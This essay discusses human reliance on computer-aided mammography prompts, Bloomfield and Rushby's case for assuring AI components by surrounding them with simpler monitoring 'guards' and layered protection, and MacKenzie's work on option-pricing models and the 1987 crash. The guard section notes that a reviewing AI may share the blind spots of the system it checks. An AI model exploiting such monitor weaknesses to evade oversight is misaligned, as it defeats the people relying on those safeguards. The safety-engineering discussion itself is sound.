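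Povyakalo and colleagues scored each reader by the share of cancers they recalled without prompts, minus the share of healthy patients they recalled by mistake. They rated each cancer's difficulty by how many readers missed it without prompts. With prompts, the 44 lower-scoring readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers. The six best readers caught about 40 percent of the 15 harder cancers without prompts, and 14.5 points fewer with them.

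The size of this loss is very uncertain. The estimate comes from about 90 pairs of decisions, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 25.7 points. The researchers also decided how to divide the readers into two groups after seeing the pattern in the data. They chose the best readers by their unaided scores, so luck may have raised those scores and made the prompts look worse. They thought this had little effect because a reader's overall score was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they caught.

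*The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) gives further evidence that the prompts could do harm. It describes a follow-up test with 30 cancers, of which the program had missed 20. Twenty readers saw the cases with prompts, and 19 others with similar experience saw them without. Excluding six cancers that were probably invisible on an X-ray, the readers with prompts caught 61 percent and the readers without them caught 73 percent. The difference was greatest for cancers on X-rays with no prompts at all. The researchers had deliberately chosen cases that the program got wrong, so the test does not show that the prompts would do harm on average in a clinic.

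Ethnographers from Edinburgh and Lancaster helped explain the result. They watched readers for about a month, in trial conditions and in ordinary screening. Readers were instructed to use the prompts only to direct their attention, but they sometimes used them to make up their minds. One said of an X-ray that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". Others took the absence of prompts as a reason not to recall the patient. They had some reason to, because the program put false prompts on most normal X-rays, and one with no prompts was therefore likely to be normal.

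These observations support the ethnographers' claim that one cannot tell from a specification how people will use a system. They also show that observation can be useful to engineers. According to Alberdi and colleagues, the fieldwork helped the statisticians avoid unrealistic assumptions in their models. The team also made two proposals, neither of which they had tested. One was to occasionally give readers made-up cases with wrong prompts, to remind them that the program makes mistakes. The other was to tune the program to find the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss, even if its average accuracy stayed the same.

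The harm to readers' accuracy supports the engineers' distinction between actual and justified trust. Readers had learned from experience that an X-ray without prompts was usually normal, but this made them more likely to miss the exceptions. They could not easily have discovered this at work, because a reader who misses a cancer does not find out right away. The researchers could detect it because they already knew which patients had cancer.

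The results give the Edinburgh view some indirect support, since the same program helped some people and hindered others. But the trial compared individual readers, not organisations, and the readers worked as if alone instead of in the usual pairs.

The program dates from the late 1990s, and Povyakalo and colleagues warned that even a newer version might have different effects, so its results should not be applied directly to today's AI systems. However, researchers still seldom study such systems where people use them. In *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, Wilson, Natali and colleagues (2025) found comparatively few prospective studies of clinical AI in real-world settings.

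### Assuring systems that contain AI

Bloomfield, who wrote with Littlewood on combining arguments, has since applied the engineers' view to AI. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) begins with the limits of testing. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about even. Aircraft makers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show this by testing alone, they would have to run a system for about 115,000 years.

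They avoid this by combining tests with an argument based on a detailed understanding of the design. If this understanding makes an assessor 95 percent confident that the system has no faults, a test without failures supports a prediction covering a period about ten times as long as the test. A manufacturer can then justify the first year of use and treat that year's experience as evidence for the next. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is not currently possible for AI components. Developers produce them by training and do not understand their inner workings well enough to be confident that they contain no faults.

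Their solution is to trust the AI component as little as possible and rely more on the system around it. Engineers should surround it with "guards", simpler components that monitor it and intervene when it is about to do something unsafe. Someone has to define "unsafe" precisely enough for a guard to detect it. The system should also have several layers of protection, including backups that work in different ways, and a plan for recovering when all of them fail. Engineers can build some guards as conventional programs and verify them formally. The AI-written proofs that Anthropic reported in 2026 could reduce the work of verification, though they would not prove anything about the AI component itself.

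This is hard to do when the guard also needs AI. A guard in a self-driving car has to know where the other vehicles are, and may need machine learning to recognise them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest protecting such a guard with simpler or different ones, down to a layer that engineers can assure by conventional means. They say that assuring AI-based perception needs more research. They also accept that making the AI component itself more reliable has a place, and describe designs that depend on that component to different degrees.

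Bloomfield and Rushby come closest to DIRC's sociologists when they warn against drawing a system's boundary too narrowly. They cite an analysis of two AI systems, one for monitoring prescription drugs and one for recognising faces in criminal justice, that revealed previously overlooked hazards in the social setting of each.

The breast-screening trial shows why a guard should also have different weaknesses from the component it checks. The program correctly marked 82 percent of the easier cancers but only 27 percent of the harder ones, so it helped readers least where they most needed help. A person or a second AI model that reviews an AI system's work may likewise miss the same things as the system, and would then protect much less than the reviewer's error rate suggests.

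## Financial markets as computer-based systems

A financial exchange fits DIRC's definition of a computer-based system, since it combines machines with traders, rules and regulators. Jones made a more specific connection when he called *An Engine, Not a Camera* a DIRC book in a discussion of procedures, which save people from having to gather information but cannot cover every exceptional case. Legislators sometimes fix a procedure in financial law, and he noted that several well-intentioned triggers had produced, or nearly produced, the opposite of the intended result. He thought MacKenzie's book looked at markets in this way.

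That describes only part of the book, which is mostly about what happens when traders use mathematical models of prices. It best fits the account of the crash of October 1987, when many investors were following similar selling rules.

### Who paid for the research

DIRC deserves only part of the credit for MacKenzie's research on finance. The University of Edinburgh's *Impact of Research on Financial Crises* dates that research from 1998, and his essay on option pricing, *Fear in the Markets*, appeared in the London Review of Books three months before DIRC began. He conducted six of the eleven interviews listed in *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie 2003) between November 1999 and June 2000, and the other five during the project, in 2001 and 2002.

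MacKenzie published four finance papers from 2001 to 2003, before his fellowship in the social studies of finance began. DIRC is the most likely source of outside funding for them, because his other grants from those years were for unrelated subjects.

The University of Edinburgh's record of the fellowship, *Social Studies of Finance*, lists the 1987 crash as a subject for detailed study and the 2006 book among the results. The dates suggest that DIRC supported the earlier research and that the fellowship helped MacKenzie finish it.

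### What an option is worth

A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price on or before a set date. A put option gives the right to sell. Options are centuries old, and many people regarded them as gambling. Britain banned them in 1734. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a method for calculating what an option should cost.

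In a hypothetical example, a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $110 or $90 in a month. A call option allows its holder to buy the share then for $100, so the option will be worth either $10 or nothing. Someone who borrows $45 and adds $5 of their own can buy half a share now. In a month the half share will be worth $55 or $45, and after repaying the loan (ignoring interest) they will have $10 or nothing, the same as the option would pay. The option should therefore cost $5. If it cost $7, traders could sell it, put $5 towards the half share and keep $2 without risk. They would keep doing this until the price fell.

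This calculation depends on how far the share might move, not on the chance that it will rise. If the share might go to $120 or $80, the same reasoning gives a price of $10.

In the full model, share prices move continuously and the investor has to keep adjusting the shares and the loan. The inputs are the share price, the price at which the holder may buy, the time left, the interest rate on a safe loan and the share's volatility, or how much its price fluctuates. Traders can look up everything except the volatility, which they have to estimate. The model also assumes that trading is free, that nobody's trades affect the share price, and that price changes follow a version of the bell curve, which makes very large changes extremely rare.

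### How traders used the model

The title of MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who had called economic theory an engine for analysing the world and not a photograph of it. MacKenzie meant that a theory can also change the world. He called this "performativity", a term that goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used "performative" for utterances such as "I apologise", which perform an action instead of describing one. The French sociologist Michel Callon had extended the idea to economics.

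MacKenzie distinguished several levels of performativity. At the weakest, people in a market merely use a theory. At the next, using the theory affects the market. At the strongest, using it makes the market more like the theory. He called the opposite effect, when using a theory makes the market less like it, "counterperformativity". Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, connects MacKenzie's interest in economics with the Strong Programme, which set out to explain successful theories as well as mistaken ones.

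The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973. *Counterperformativity* (MacKenzie and Bamford, 2018) reports that a trader named Mathew Gladstein found that call options there cost 30 to 40 percent more than the model indicated. He phoned Scholes and told him the model was a joke. Scholes checked it and persuaded him that the options were overpriced, so Gladstein asked his firm for more money to sell them.

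Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices, with instructions for a strategy called "spreading". A trader can run the model backwards to work out the volatility that an option's price implies. Two options on the same share should imply the same volatility, because it is a property of the share. If one implies 20 percent and the other 25, the trader buys the first and sells the second. When enough traders do this, the gap closes.

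Regulators used the model too. They let professional options traders hedge entirely with borrowed money as long as their shareholdings were close to the ratio calculated from the model. This made one of the model's assumptions, that traders can borrow freely, more accurate.

The economist Mark Rubinstein tested the model on Chicago prices from 1976 to 1978, and MacKenzie judged the fit good by the standards of social science. The fit was difficult to measure. In one case, options on Polaroid shares traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the share price stayed at $37.50. Rubinstein used weighted averages and left out the first and last 1,000 seconds of each day because he considered prices then artificial. These were often the busiest periods, so the good fit applies to the market's calmer hours. His main test was whether options on the same share implied the same volatility. Traders who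 used spreading were removing the discrepancies that would have made the model fail.

The fit improved further in the early 1980s for options on share indices, but worsened after the 1987 crash. Options on the same asset began to imply different volatilities depending on the price at which the holder could buy or sell it, and MacKenzie and Bamford reported in 2018 that the old pattern had not returned.

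### Portfolio insurance

An investor who fears a fall in share prices can buy put options, but these are expensive. In 1976 the economist Hayne Leland realised that an investor could get a similar result by trading as the model prescribed for imitating a put. This technique, which became known as portfolio insurance, required investors to sell more shares as prices fell.

This example uses invented figures and a simpler rule than Leland's. A fund has $100 million, and its manager wants its value never to fall below $90 million. Its program keeps five times the amount above this floor in shares and the rest in cash, so it starts with $50 million in shares. A hundred funds do the same, and each $1 billion of sales lowers share prices by 3 percent. Bad news then causes an initial 10 percent fall in share prices.

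| Round | Fall in share price | Value of each fund | Shares the rule allows | Sale by each fund | Sales by all 100 funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $95m | $25m | $20m | $2bn |
| 2 | 6% | $93.5m | $17.5m | $6m | $0.6bn |
| 3 | 1.8% | $93.2m | $15.9m | $1.3m | $0.13bn |

The sales soon die out, but by then share prices have fallen by about 17 percent instead of 10. With 200 funds the total fall is about 28 percent.

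Every program has met its specification, because each fund is still above its floor. One could prove that this rule always protects the floor as long as the price never drops by more than 20 percent between trades, and in this example it never drops that much, even with 200 funds. But shareholders without such a program lose 28 percent instead of 10.

The programs rely on being able to sell without moving the price. Jones recommended writing down such assumptions as "rely conditions", so that people can consider them before putting a system into use. He did not apply this to investment funds, and it would have been only a partial remedy. A fund that tested the assumption using only its own sales would find it almost exactly true, since selling $20 million lowers the price by only 0.06 percent. To find the problem, someone would have to know how many other funds had the same rule.

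### October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6 percent, its worst day ever. The broader S&P 500 index fell by about 20 percent, and futures on it, which are contracts based on its future level, fell by 29 percent. Portfolio insurers mostly sold these futures instead of shares. On the model's assumptions, the probability of such a fall in the futures was about 1 in 10<sup>160</sup>.

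The futures trader at Leland's firm told his bosses that day that if he made all the sales the method required, prices would "go to zero". He saw the danger as it happened, but his warning does not establish how much of the fall the insurers caused. Many people had expected share prices to drop after a long boom, and frightened investors who followed no formula were selling too. It seemed impossible to MacKenzie to determine how much portfolio insurance had contributed. The fellowship record mentions evidence but "no definitive proof" that it made the crash worse.

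The change in option prices after the crash does not show that use of the model helped to cause or worsen it, as counterperformativity requires. A crash with any cause would have taught traders to fear large falls and charge more for protection against them. MacKenzie's evidence that the model shaped prices in the 1970s is therefore stronger than his evidence that its use undermined it in 1987.

His account of how the market survived is better supported. Each evening the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the S&P futures traded, had to collect money from traders who had lost and pay those who had won. The amount was usually $120 million, but that night it was about twenty times as much. By morning, $400 million was still missing. Leo Melamed, a leading figure at the exchange, telephoned an executive he knew at its bank, who said she could do nothing. Then the bank's chairman happened to walk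 in and agreed to cover the money, three minutes before trading was due to start. If the bank had followed its usual procedure, the exchange would have stayed closed. The episode illustrates Jones's argument for keeping people in such systems because they can recognise when breaking a rule is safer than following it.

### Margin calls, credit ratings and imitation

MacKenzie and Bamford describe a rule that comes closer to Jones's triggers. The Options Clearing Corporation, which guarantees options traded on American exchanges, requires deposits called "margin" and uses a statistical model to set their size. If the model uses a bell curve, one extreme price change can suddenly raise the estimated risk, and the corporation would then demand large new deposits in the middle of a crisis. Its staff feared that this would make prices even more volatile, so they chose a curve on which extreme changes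 are fairly common and a single one would barely alter the estimate. In effect, they treated the traders' reactions as part of the system they were designing.

The credit-rating agencies were less careful before the banking crisis of 2007–08. They gave sellers of complex debt products the software used to rate those products. Sellers could then search for the riskiest, and so highest-paying, bundle of loans that would still get a top rating. Default rates on one type of mortgage security were around a hundred times the rate assumed in a leading agency's model. MacKenzie and Bamford point out that the model's assumptions had been defensible given earlier experience. In their view, sellers undermined those assumptions by exploiting the model.

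Firms can also become dependent on each other by imitation. Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund, a private investment fund, whose partners included Merton and Scholes. It looked for small differences in price between similar assets, such as new American government bonds and slightly older ones, and bet that the differences would shrink. According to MacKenzie's *Arbitrage*, a chapter of the 2006 book, the fund managed $126 billion in August 1997, of which only $6.7 billion was its own capital. A year later it was close to bankruptcy, and a group of banks rescued it with new capital. MacKenzie emphasised the role of imitation, whereas many commentators blamed blind faith in mathematical models. The fund's success had led other firms to copy its trades, so many of them held overlapping positions. When Russia defaulted on its debt in 1998, firms that had lost money there sold assets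 elsewhere to raise cash, which moved prices against everyone with similar positions. Heavy borrowing made the fund vulnerable, but so many of its seemingly independent trades lost money together because the same firms held them. A proof and a set of tests can similarly seem independent but share one faulty specification.

### Was the model simply right?

In his 2003 article, MacKenzie considered the objection that option prices had moved towards the model because it was correct and traders gradually learned this. He answered "Not so", because prices moved away from the model again after 1987. This shows that traders had not discovered a permanent truth about options, but the model could still have been right for the market of the early 1980s and wrong for the later one, when traders were more nervous.

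A critic might say the crash proved that share prices had never followed the model's curve. MacKenzie could reply that this makes the earlier fit more puzzling, because option prices had closely matched a formula based on a false assumption. Traders' use of the formula would help to explain the match.

A more serious difficulty is that the model appeared in the same year as the Chicago exchange, where professionals could compete to sell options for the first time. MacKenzie and Bamford accept that this competition may have lowered prices and that nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the model. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) had stated outright that the theory succeeded because markets changed and traders used it, not because it discovered existing patterns. The 2006 book presents it as a conjecture that the model helped produce its own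 success.

MacKenzie never claimed that just any formula would have worked. If Black and Scholes had made an algebraic mistake and published prices twice as high, people who relied on them would have lost money and stopped using them. Santos and Rodrigues (2009) examined Callon's stronger thesis, that economists can make a theory true by building markets to match it, and concluded that research so far had not supported it. The evidence on spreading supports the narrower claim that traders who used the model helped bring the prices of different options into line with one another.

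### Can a market fail?

DIRC's engineers judged a system by comparing what it did with what it was supposed to do, but people don't agree on what a market is supposed to do. People who had sold futures before 19 October made money that day, and some economists might regard a sharp fall as a useful correction. Calling the crash a dependability failure may therefore stretch the term too far.

One answer, not taken from MacKenzie, is to judge a market by the services it provides rather than by its price level. A clearing house has to collect and pay out money before the next day's trading. An exchange has to let people trade, and index futures should move roughly in step with the index. In October 1987 the futures fell nine percentage points further than the index, trading in most New York shares stopped the next day for lack of buyers, and the Chicago clearing house only just met its deadline.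 The people who ran these services would have recognised all three as failures or near-failures. No comparable standard exists for whether share prices should have fallen by 5 percent or by 20.
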